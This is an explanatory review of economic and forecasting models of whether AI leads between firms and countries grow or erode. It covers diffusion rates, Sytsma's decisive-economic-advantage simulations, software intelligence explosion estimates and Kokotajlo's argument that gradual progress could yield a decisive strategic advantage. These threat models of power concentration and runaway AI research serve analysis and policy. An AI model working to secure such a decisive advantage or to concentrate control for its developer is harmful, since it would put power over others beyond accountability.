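# Whether leads in AI compound or erode, and what that means for lasting power

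## What a lead in AI is, and why its durability is disputed

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is one developer's or country's advantage in capability over the others at a given date. The most capable systems at that date make up the frontier, and a follower is a developer or country whose best system falls short of it. Researchers disagree about whether a lead grows or shrinks over time. Some expect it to grow because the leader can use its better systems and larger income to build even better systems. Others expect followers to narrow it, as they did with earlier technologies.

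Outsiders cannot see the whole frontier, because developers keep some systems to themselves or share them with only a few partners. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, according to *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition between the United States and China. Most comparisons therefore cover the published frontier, meaning the best systems that outsiders can use or test.

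### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, code and images and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Further training refines the model for particular tasks, and the finished model can use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that recent gains came increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, although larger initial training runs still helped.

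Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train, test and run its systems. It requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a developer's compute between serving customers, research into more capable models and research into safety. All three draw on the same chips, so a developer that wins more customers has less compute left for research until it buys more.

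Algorithms are the methods for training and running models. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in those methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Data is what a model learns from. Skilled staff find better methods and can take what they know to another employer. Money from investors or customers pays for all the other inputs.

Training produces a file of weights. Many companies keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Publishing the weights does not necessarily reveal the training data or method, but the developer can no longer withdraw the capability. No one can therefore have exclusive access to the level of capability that the best open-weight model has reached.

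### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"How far ahead is the leader?" has at least three answers, which Gan separates:

- the capability gap, the difference in measured capability between leader and follower on the same date;
- the calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability;
- the catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now.

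Suppose the leader scores 120 on some index of capability, the follower scores 108, and both have been gaining 2 points a month. The gap is 12 points, and the lag is six months, because the leader scored 108 six months ago.

The catch-up time depends on where the follower's 2 points a month come from. Suppose half a point comes from its own research and 1.5 points come from the leader, through published ideas, imitated products and former employees. This second source is diffusion, the spread of knowledge or capability from the leader to others. It shrinks as the follower catches up, because less remains to copy. If the leader halted, this follower would still be about 3.6 points behind after six months and would draw level after about 11.

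Gan gives the general formula. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap when the leader halts, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then moves at speed *a* + *δG*, which falls as *G* falls, and the catch-up time is

T = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

In the example *δ* is 1.5/12, or 0.125, so T is ln(4)/0.125, or 11.1 months. A follower that gained all 2 points a month through its own research would need six months, which is equal to its lag.

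Gan's own scenario uses an index that runs from 0, where AI systems automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. The follower starts about 0.058 behind, with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Gan bases these durations on *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and infers from them that diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress. The durations are judgements, and the inferred share is sensitive to them. In a simpler version of the model where research speed is constant, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%.

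Catch-up can also be quicker than the lag suggests. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, without relying on diffusion. Because compute keeps growing, the follower makes the same progress faster than the leader did.

The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. If both developers in the first example doubled their pace to 4 points a month and stayed six months apart, the gap would grow from 12 points to 24. Observers could then correctly describe the lead as steady or widening, depending on whether they measured it in months or points.

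The choice of measure also causes difficulty. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use AI systems to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer errors between checks. The other wants the system to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. The first engineer's measure has a ceiling of 100% success, while the second's has no ceiling.

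Whether a lead appears to shrink or grow can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the follower's model fails at 1% of steps and the leader's at 0.5%. The follower completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and the leader about 95%. The longest task that each completes half the time is about 69 steps for the follower and 138 for the leader. If both cut their error rates tenfold, success on the ten-step task rises to 99.0% and 99.5%, and the gap shrinks from about five percentage points to half a point. The longest tasks grow to about 693 and 1,386 steps, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

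Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, assuming both benefit from better chips and methods. In the long run, the gap between them closes on any measure with an upper limit, though it can widen for years first. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute (for measures that grow smoothly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

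### Who holds the lead

A lead can belong to one firm, a small group of firms or a country, and it can erode at one of these levels while persisting at another. For example, three firms in the same country might overtake one another every few months, so that none stays first for long. If every foreign developer remains behind all three, the country still has its lead, and so do the three firms as a group.

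Some evidence suggests that leads between firms erode. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a statistical study of large language models (LLMs), compares developers' new models with the ones they replaced, capability by capability. Developers improved more in the capabilities where they lagged. However, once the analysis accounted for the old model's level, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model, so developers were not necessarily learning from whoever was ahead. Diminishing returns, which make the next gain easier for whoever is behind, could produce the same pattern, but the data cannot identify the cause.

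Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. Closed models also had a lead over open-weight ones, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put at less than a year.

Whose power is at stake also depends on whether the lead is measured between firms or between countries. If three firms in the leading country are closely matched, their customers can switch between them, so no firm can dictate terms alone. But a foreign government that none of the three will supply still faces the country's full lead, however fiercely the firms compete.

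### The case that a lead compounds

A developer with the best models can use them in its own research to write code and help run experiments. Its research then goes faster than a rival's, its next models are better by a wider margin, and those models speed up the research again. The best models also attract the most customers. Customers' payments buy chips for larger training runs and more experiments, and their use of the product shows the developer where the models fail. Each of these loops is a flywheel, meaning an advantage that produces a resource which increases the same advantage.

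The loops reinforce one another. Anthropic argues that algorithms are no substitute for compute, because researchers need compute to discover them, and more chips allow more experiments and so more discoveries. On this account, a follower that is short of chips also falls behind in methods, and its disadvantage grows as AI systems take over more of the research. Automating research might set AI apart from earlier technologies, which earned the money to pay for better machines but still needed people to invent them.

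The case that a lead in AI can last does not depend on secrecy, though secrecy would strengthen it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that models competition between two economic blocs, describes how a leader could stay ahead even when knowledge spreads. The leader earns more from its AI systems and reinvests the income in chips and data centres faster than its rival can respond. Both sides might then know how to build the same models, but only the leader could afford to run them throughout its economy.

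The best-known form of this expectation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead could arise even if AI progress were gradual, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that faster economic growth could by itself make one actor dominant. Anthropic applies the argument to the United States and China in a paper that recommends tighter limits on Chinese developers' access to chips and on their use of American models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with those developers.

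### The case that a lead erodes

A follower has the easier task. The leader's success shows it that something is possible, and often roughly how, so it can skip the leader's failed experiments. It can also learn from published research, from researchers who change jobs, and by studying products on sale. A profitable lead also draws investment to the leader's rivals. The leader has already made the cheap improvements and pays more for each new one. Chips and methods improve for followers too, so a fixed budget buys more capability every year.

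Some earlier technological leads have eroded. Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain's monopoly of industrial machinery, which Britain actively tried to preserve, and America's dominance in semiconductors. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match frontier American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. Erosion can continue until a capability is commonplace. A computer's victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov was once a surprise, but Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the best human players.

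These precedents are better evidence that leads end than of how soon they end, and a lead that takes decades to erode can confer a great deal of power in the meantime. Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's success narrowed a gap in capability but did not change the gaps in infrastructure and deployment.

Sytsma traces this second expectation to the economics of technological change, and to sceptics of decisive strategic advantage who point to imitation, mobile capital and the limits of organisations. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to AI in 2025, arguing that "meek" models, which are trained on a fixed budget, would in the long run match frontier models on several common measures. They have since narrowed the claim in work with Fogelson, and now expect concentration in some fields and wide diffusion in others.

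Few people in either camp deny that ideas spread or that AI systems can help with AI research. The camps disagree about which process is faster and whether the balance between the two processes will shift as AI systems do more of the research. Bengio and colleagues leave that open, and consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

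### Why the answer bears on power

How long a lead in AI lasts determines how long a small group can keep control of the strongest systems. If followers stay six months behind, the leader has each new capability to itself for six months, and has a newer one by the time they acquire it. Whether this gives the leader much power depends on what it can do in six months that others cannot later undo.

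For some capabilities, a lead of half a year may be long enough to matter. The AI model Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system.

If leads compound, leaders spend longer as the only ones with a given capability. Fogelson and colleagues expect that the owners of large amounts of compute could then set the terms on which everyone else uses the strongest systems, and forbid uses that would hurt their interests. If leads erode, fewer people can exercise that kind of control, but more people gain dangerous capabilities, and export controls on chips would delay a rival but not hold it back permanently.

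Expectations about how long a lead will last can affect what governments do, even if they are wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can. They attribute the race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A government that expected the advantage to fade would have less reason to hurry.

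A lead also lets its holder slow down. In Gan's scenario, the leader can halt for up to 12 months and spend that time on safety research before the follower catches up.

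## When a lead grows, settles or disappears

A lead in AI can grow without limit, settle at a constant size or disappear, depending on how strongly it reinforces itself and how quickly knowledge reaches the follower. Two economic models from 2026 put these forces into equations. Sytsma models the incomes of two economies and finds that a head start of a few months can sometimes grow into a hundredfold difference. Gan models the capability of two countries' AI systems and finds that a leader with a lasting advantage in research speed ends up a constant distance ahead.

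### Three gaps between two economies

Sytsma compares a leader and a follower, each either a country or a bloc. He assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that its owners can control it. An economy's income per person then depends on the quality of its technology, how widely it has deployed AI, and how much capital it has, such as buildings and machines.

The equations track gaps between the two economies. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Δx is the gap in technology, Δz the gap in deployment and Δh the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power supply that run AI systems. In the simplest case, where capital moves quickly and costs the same in both economies, the income gap Δy is the sum of Δx and Δz, so a leader with 1.5 times the technology and twice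 the effective workforce, counting AI, would have three times the income.

The three gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β Δz

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ (Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Yearly growth (if positive) or decay (if negative) of the technology gap on its own | −0.30 to 0.50 |
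| λz | Yearly decay of the deployment gap on its own | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Yearly decay of the hardware gap on its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Strength with which deployment improves technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Strength with which better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Strength with which higher income pays for more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength with which scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
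| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

The τ term applies only when hardware is "scarce", which in this model means that the leader's advantage in deployment (Δz) exceeds its advantage in hardware (Δh). The technology gap then responds to Δh instead of Δz, because a leader can learn only from the systems it has the hardware to run.

The most important parameter, λx, determines whether the technology gap shrinks or grows by itself. Diffusion lowers λx, while AI systems that speed up their owner's research raise it. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else acted on it. If the AI systems' effect outweighs diffusion, λx is positive and the gap grows. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace.

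### Two conditions for a growing lead

The head start fades after a few months or years, and from then on only the feedbacks matter. Suppose that hardware is ample and that all three gaps decay on their own. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap each year, which is enough to sustain a technology gap of β/|λx| against diffusion. A technology gap of 1 in turn sustains a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. If these two numbers multiply to more than 1, each gap is always smaller than the other can sustain, and both keep growing. The lead therefore grows if

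β × ρ > λx × λz.

If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI systems, learns from them and earns more. The lead then grows if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

The second μ appears because hardware itself raises income, which pays for more hardware and offsets some of the decay. In both cases, a lead also grows whenever λx is above zero, no matter how weak the other feedbacks are.

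Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback widens an early AI lead until a rival can no longer restore the balance. The term describes the direction of change, so a 30% lead that keeps growing can qualify, while a threefold lead that shrinks does not.

He illustrates the model with several sets of values. Putting them into the two conditions gives these results:

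| Scenario | Ample hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.010 against 0.015: shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: grows | 0.015 against 0.005: grows |

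The "stable gap" scenario sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With these values, the lead grows when hardware is ample and shrinks when it is scarce. Hardware cannot stay ample, because if the lead kept growing, the hardware gap would reach only about 30% of the deployment gap. Hardware therefore becomes scarce soon after the head start ends, and the lead begins to shrink.

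The equations imply that the gap eventually halves only about every 32 years, so it looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. A lead can therefore meet his definition of convergence and still last for decades.

### How often leads grew in the simulations

No one has measured β or ρ for AI of this kind, and the other values are uncertain too, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters chosen at random from the ranges above. He varied the length of the head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and how quickly capital responds to higher productivity.

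About 20% of the runs converged, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. Depending on the settings, between 39% and 62% of runs reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20. Longer head starts made such a gap more common. With fast capital, the share rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a 24-month one. To open a 100-fold gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

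Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold mark, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing research. The hardware loop drove another 80, and the deployment loop alone drove two. Pure deployment loops are rare partly because growing deployment tends to use up the available hardware, and then the hardware loop takes over. The median run with self-reinforcing research took about 10 years to reach the mark, compared with about 14.5 years for the median run without it.

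Sytsma concludes that decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions. The frequencies are weak evidence for this because they depend on the ranges he chose. He draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive in 62.5% of draws, and every positive value guarantees divergence.

Outcomes differ sharply with the sign of λx. Of 4,000 draws, about 2,500 should have a positive λx and 1,500 a negative one. Roughly 78% of the positive group reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the negative group. All of the roughly 840 converging runs must be in the negative group, where they make up more than half. For someone who doubts that AI research will reinforce itself, the simulations are therefore mild evidence for convergence, while anyone who expects it to has already assumed most of the divergence they show.

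The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who suggested in 2025 that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself, and arrives at 0.53 a year. This is how far the leader would pull ahead each year, whatever the size of its lead. In the equation, though, λx multiplies the gap, so the yearly addition grows as the gap grows. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant yearly addition would belong in the φ term, and if it continued alongside diffusion, the gap could settle instead of growing without limit.

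Divergence can also be very mild. Between 16% and 38% of runs diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, and in these the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. With mid-range values, a three-month head start would produce a ratio of about 1.28 before any feedback acted. Many of these leads were growing but remained too small to give the leader much power.

The equations also assume that diffusion removes the same percentage of a large gap as of a small one. That percentage could rise with the gap, because a follower that is far behind might have more to copy and stronger reasons to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap would then stop growing at a finite size, though possibly a very large one. For example, suppose λx is 0.10 near parity and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the technology gap. Ignoring the other feedbacks, the gap would stop growing at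 2, with the leader's technology about 7.4 times as good as the follower's.

Sytsma's model also leaves out alliances and other countries' responses, and covers only income. Even a 100-fold income gap would therefore not show how much military or political power the leader had.

### Acting after the lead has opened

Sytsma then asks what a follower could still do once the leader has five times its income. He tests two policy packages, each in a weak, medium and strong version, and keeps them in force for the rest of the run. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards.

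The table gives the share of runs in which each package kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20:

| Follower's policy | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years with self-reinforcing research and 4.9 years without it. A follower can weaken several links in the slow loop through income and hardware, whereas self-reinforcing research continues even when the leader's expansion slows.

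The low success rates in the first column also reflect how little the policies change λx. Medium denial lowers it by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while the positive draws go as high as 0.50. Most of these draws stay positive under either policy, so the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that slowed the leader's research more, or spread its results faster, could perform better. The high rates in the second column call for caution because they come from only about 80 runs and assume that the policies cost the follower nothing, even though it is by then much poorer than the country whose supplies it is trying to cut.

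Sytsma argues that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. Early action clearly helps against self-reinforcing research, where strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of runs if it begins early, and the rate falls quickly with delay. Against the slower loops, strength also matters a great deal. Even at the fivefold mark, tripling the strength of denial raises its success rate from 30% to 93%.

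### A lead that settles

A third outcome appears if the leader keeps a lasting advantage in research speed. In Gan's simpler model, a leader advancing at a constant speed *v* widens the capability gap *G*, while the follower's own research (*a*) and diffusion (*δG*) narrow it. The gap therefore changes by *v* − *a* − *δG* a month. A small gap grows because the leader's research is faster. A large gap shrinks because diffusion takes more from it. The two effects balance at

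G = (v − a)/δ.

In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, this gives (2 − 0.5)/0.125, or 12 points, so that gap has already settled. If the leader's research doubles to 4 points a month and the follower's stays the same, the gap settles at 28 points, but the lag rises only to seven months. At 20 points a month, the gap would settle at 156 points and the lag at 7.8 months.

The lag in this example can never reach eight months. Once the gap has settled, both developers move at speed *v*, and diffusion supplies *δG* of the follower's progress. The calendar lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, *G*/*v*, so it equals the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, divided by *δ*. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the steady lag cannot exceed 1/*δ*. In Gan's main calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, so the steady lag is at most about 9.4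 months, even for a follower that does no research of its own.

The ceiling still holds if the leader accelerates. A pure imitator's capability is a weighted average of the leader's past capabilities, which are on average 1/*δ* months old. If the leader has been speeding up, its recent gains raise this average above the leader's level 1/*δ* months ago, so the imitator trails by less than 1/*δ* months. For a leader whose speed doubles every year, the ceiling at Gan's diffusion rate would be about 7.5 months.

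The fuller version of the model includes this kind of acceleration. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the top of Gan's capability index as at the bottom. In a numerical solution of the published equations for a full-speed race, the capability gap grows about elevenfold over the 18-month takeoff, from 0.06 to about 0.64, while the lag falls from six months to about five.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

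The ceiling applies to a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so catching up can take longer than 1/*δ*.

Gan shows that the size of this effect depends only on *u*, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. A follower that had been keeping pace catches up in (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times its original lag. The catch-up time almost equals the lag when diffusion is negligible, is about 1.4 times the lag when diffusion and own research contribute equally, and is twice the lag when diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research.

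A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it. In the main calibration, a leader can stay ahead by devoting only about 0.86% of its compute to capability research.

This figure is so low because the follower in the calibration is very weak. At the same date and capability, its own research would run at about 13% of the leader's speed, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. The follower has to be this weak for a six-month lag to be consistent with a catch-up time of 12 months. If 41% of the follower's initial progress instead came from diffusion and the rest from its own research, it would catch up in 7.6 months.

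Like the lag and the catch-up time, the 18-month takeoff is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also attributes the takeoff's length to that group's estimate. The group's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

A slower takeoff barely changes the diffusion rate, which rises from 10.6% to 11.2% a month if the takeoff lasts 36 months. The assumed lag matters far more. With a 12-month catch-up time in the simpler model, a four-month lag gives a diffusion rate of about 23.5% a month and a ceiling of about 4.3 months, while an eight-month lag gives about 7.3% and 13.7 months. Because Gan infers the diffusion rate from an assumed lag, the 9.4-month ceiling is not independent evidence that followers will stay close.

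### Two very different rates of diffusion

The models differ most in how quickly knowledge spreads. At Gan's rate, diffusion alone halves a gap in about 6.5 months. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's range, a λx of −0.30 a year, halving it takes 2.3 years. He bases that range on studies of how quickly the results of research and development lose value; a standard assumption is 15% a year.

The two may measure different things. Gan's index describes the best AI system in each country, while the technology gap in Sytsma's model covers the productivity of a whole economy. A follower might match a frontier model within months and still need years to reorganise its industries around AI. But if productivity spread as fast as AI capability does in Gan's calibration, λx would be about −1.28 a year. The "stable gap" lead would then shrink even with ample hardware, because 0.08 would be less than 0.19.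 Only much stronger feedback from deployment could keep the lead growing.

Observed lags can help test the faster rate, at which diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If followers stayed well over nine months behind a leader that was advancing steadily or accelerating, diffusion could not be that fast. A shorter lag would be harder to interpret, because a follower with strong research of its own can stay close to the frontier even when diffusion is slow.

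## AI systems that speed up AI research

In Sytsma's simulations, whether a lead kept growing depended mostly on λx, which is positive when AI systems speed up their owner's research by more than diffusion helps the follower. The speed-up builds on itself because a better model does more of the research, so the developer finds improvements sooner and the next model can do even more.

The feedback loop in which AI improves AI can run quickly if it needs only better software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved model back to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at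 least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

### When progress keeps accelerating

New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a larger research workforce does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe the balance between added research effort and harder-to-find ideas with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software "doubles" when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips.

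Imagine that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is exactly 1, the AI workforce has doubled by the time total effort has doubled, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is higher, the workforce has more than doubled, so the next doubling comes sooner. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling of software takes six months and *r* stays constant:

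| *r* | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 0.3 months |

In practice *r* would eventually fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits, so any acceleration would be temporary.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. These figures cover only efficiency, and the researchers expect *r* to be higher once they count new capabilities. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025) put *r* between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited compute. Chan and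 colleagues use newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that, at those values and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, assuming nobody deliberately slows it. They are more confident about loops in which AI systems also design chips (65%) or build them (80%), but each cycle of those loops takes longer.

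### A weaker loop can still matter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in a form that also covers partial automation. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

a + b × c > 1.

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of algorithmic progress. It is low if each advance makes the next one much harder to find. The other terms describe the loop through AI systems, where *c* is the effect of better algorithms on a model's capability and *b* is the effect of that capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. Studies of past software and AI research generally find that *a* alone is below 1.

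When staff or compute also grow, a loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still make a large difference. With constant elasticities, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to 1/(1 − *a* − *bc*). If *a* is 0.4 and the loop adds another 0.4 (*bc*), the total of 0.8 is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but the same growth in research staff eventually makes algorithmic efficiency grow three times as fast as it would without the loop. AI systems could therefore widen a gap substantially without causing an intelligence explosion.

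### Compute, people and time

Eth and Davidson recognised two obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. They expected these obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, partly because experiments and training runs need less computing power as algorithms improve.

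Critics replied that software has improved about as fast as hardware has grown, both before and since the rise of deep learning. One would expect this if researchers needed more compute to make discoveries. But the history is hard to interpret because research staff and compute grew at the same time.

The disagreement is about how well extra research labour can make up for scarce compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough labour can overcome any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and research speed has a ceiling however many AI researchers a developer runs. One suggestion in the debate was to start from existing estimates for labour and capital, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute begin with equal weight, unlimited labour would raise research speed at most 1.8-fold at the bottom of that range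 and about 100-fold at the top. Research can therefore speed up a great deal even when compute is a bottleneck, if the elasticity is near the top of the range.

Direct evidence from AI companies is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they account for the growing size of frontier models.

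The second result matters if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion would not be possible in that case, but they do not know whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

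Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI systems for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model to separate two benefits of better technology, leaving out bottlenecks in experimental compute. Greater efficiency gets more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks complement one another, extra AI labour helps less and less if the human share does not shrink. In the extreme case where research needs every task in fixed proportions, AI systems would have to take over at least 75% of the work to make research four times as fast, even if they finished their part instantly.

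Training time is another limit. The longest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a leader that is six months ahead could complete about two of them back to back before the follower reached the point where the leader had started. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further.

### A constant lag with a growing gap

Now suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds AI systems that make its research four times as fast. The follower builds equally good systems six months later, when it reaches the same capability. The table measures capability in months of progress at the old pace, counted from the capability level at which research speeds up.

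| Months since the leader's speed-up | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 | 6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 6 months |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6 months |

By the time the follower's research speeds up, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace. The gap in progress has quadrupled, but the time lag is still six months because the follower is going through the same steps as the leader.

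A software intelligence explosion could open a much larger gap in the same way. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI systems fully automate AI research. They put the chance of at least three years of progress within four months at about 40%, and of at least ten years at about 10%. In either case, the leader would make all that progress before a follower six months behind had automated its own research. These probabilities depend on the ranges Davidson and Houlden chose for uncertain quantities. They say, for example, that their estimate of how far software is from its limits involves a fair amount of guesswork.

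For the lag itself to grow, the follower must advance more slowly than the leader did at the same capability. The lag changes each month by

1 − (follower's speed now) / (leader's speed when it had the follower's present capability).

A shortage of compute for research could have this effect. If the follower's AI systems only doubled its pace, the lag would grow by half a month every month after its speed-up. A year later, the lag would be 12 months and the gap would be 48 months.

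The lag also depends on when the leader sells access to its new model. If it does so immediately, and the follower can use the model just as well for research, both speed up on the same day, so the gap stays at six and the lag falls to a month and a half. If the leader waits three months, the gap settles at 15 and the lag at 3.75 months. Keeping the model private for the full six months preserves the original lag but does not lengthen it, because by then the follower has built its own.

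Secrecy lengthens the lag only if it cuts off help the follower was already receiving. In the earlier example, the follower gained half a point a month from its own research and 1.5 points from diffusion. If it lost all the diffusion while its own research continued at the same speed, the lag would grow by three quarters of a month each month.

The lag can also shrink during an acceleration, as it does in Gan's fuller model, where the follower benefits from growing compute and continuing diffusion.

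### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that gradual AI progress could give one developer a decisive strategic advantage. He considered a "soft takeoff", a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough for such an advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution, so in a soft takeoff a lead of three years to about four months might be enough. Technological leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought it reasonably likely that a developer could keep one for a few years if it hoarded its innovations.

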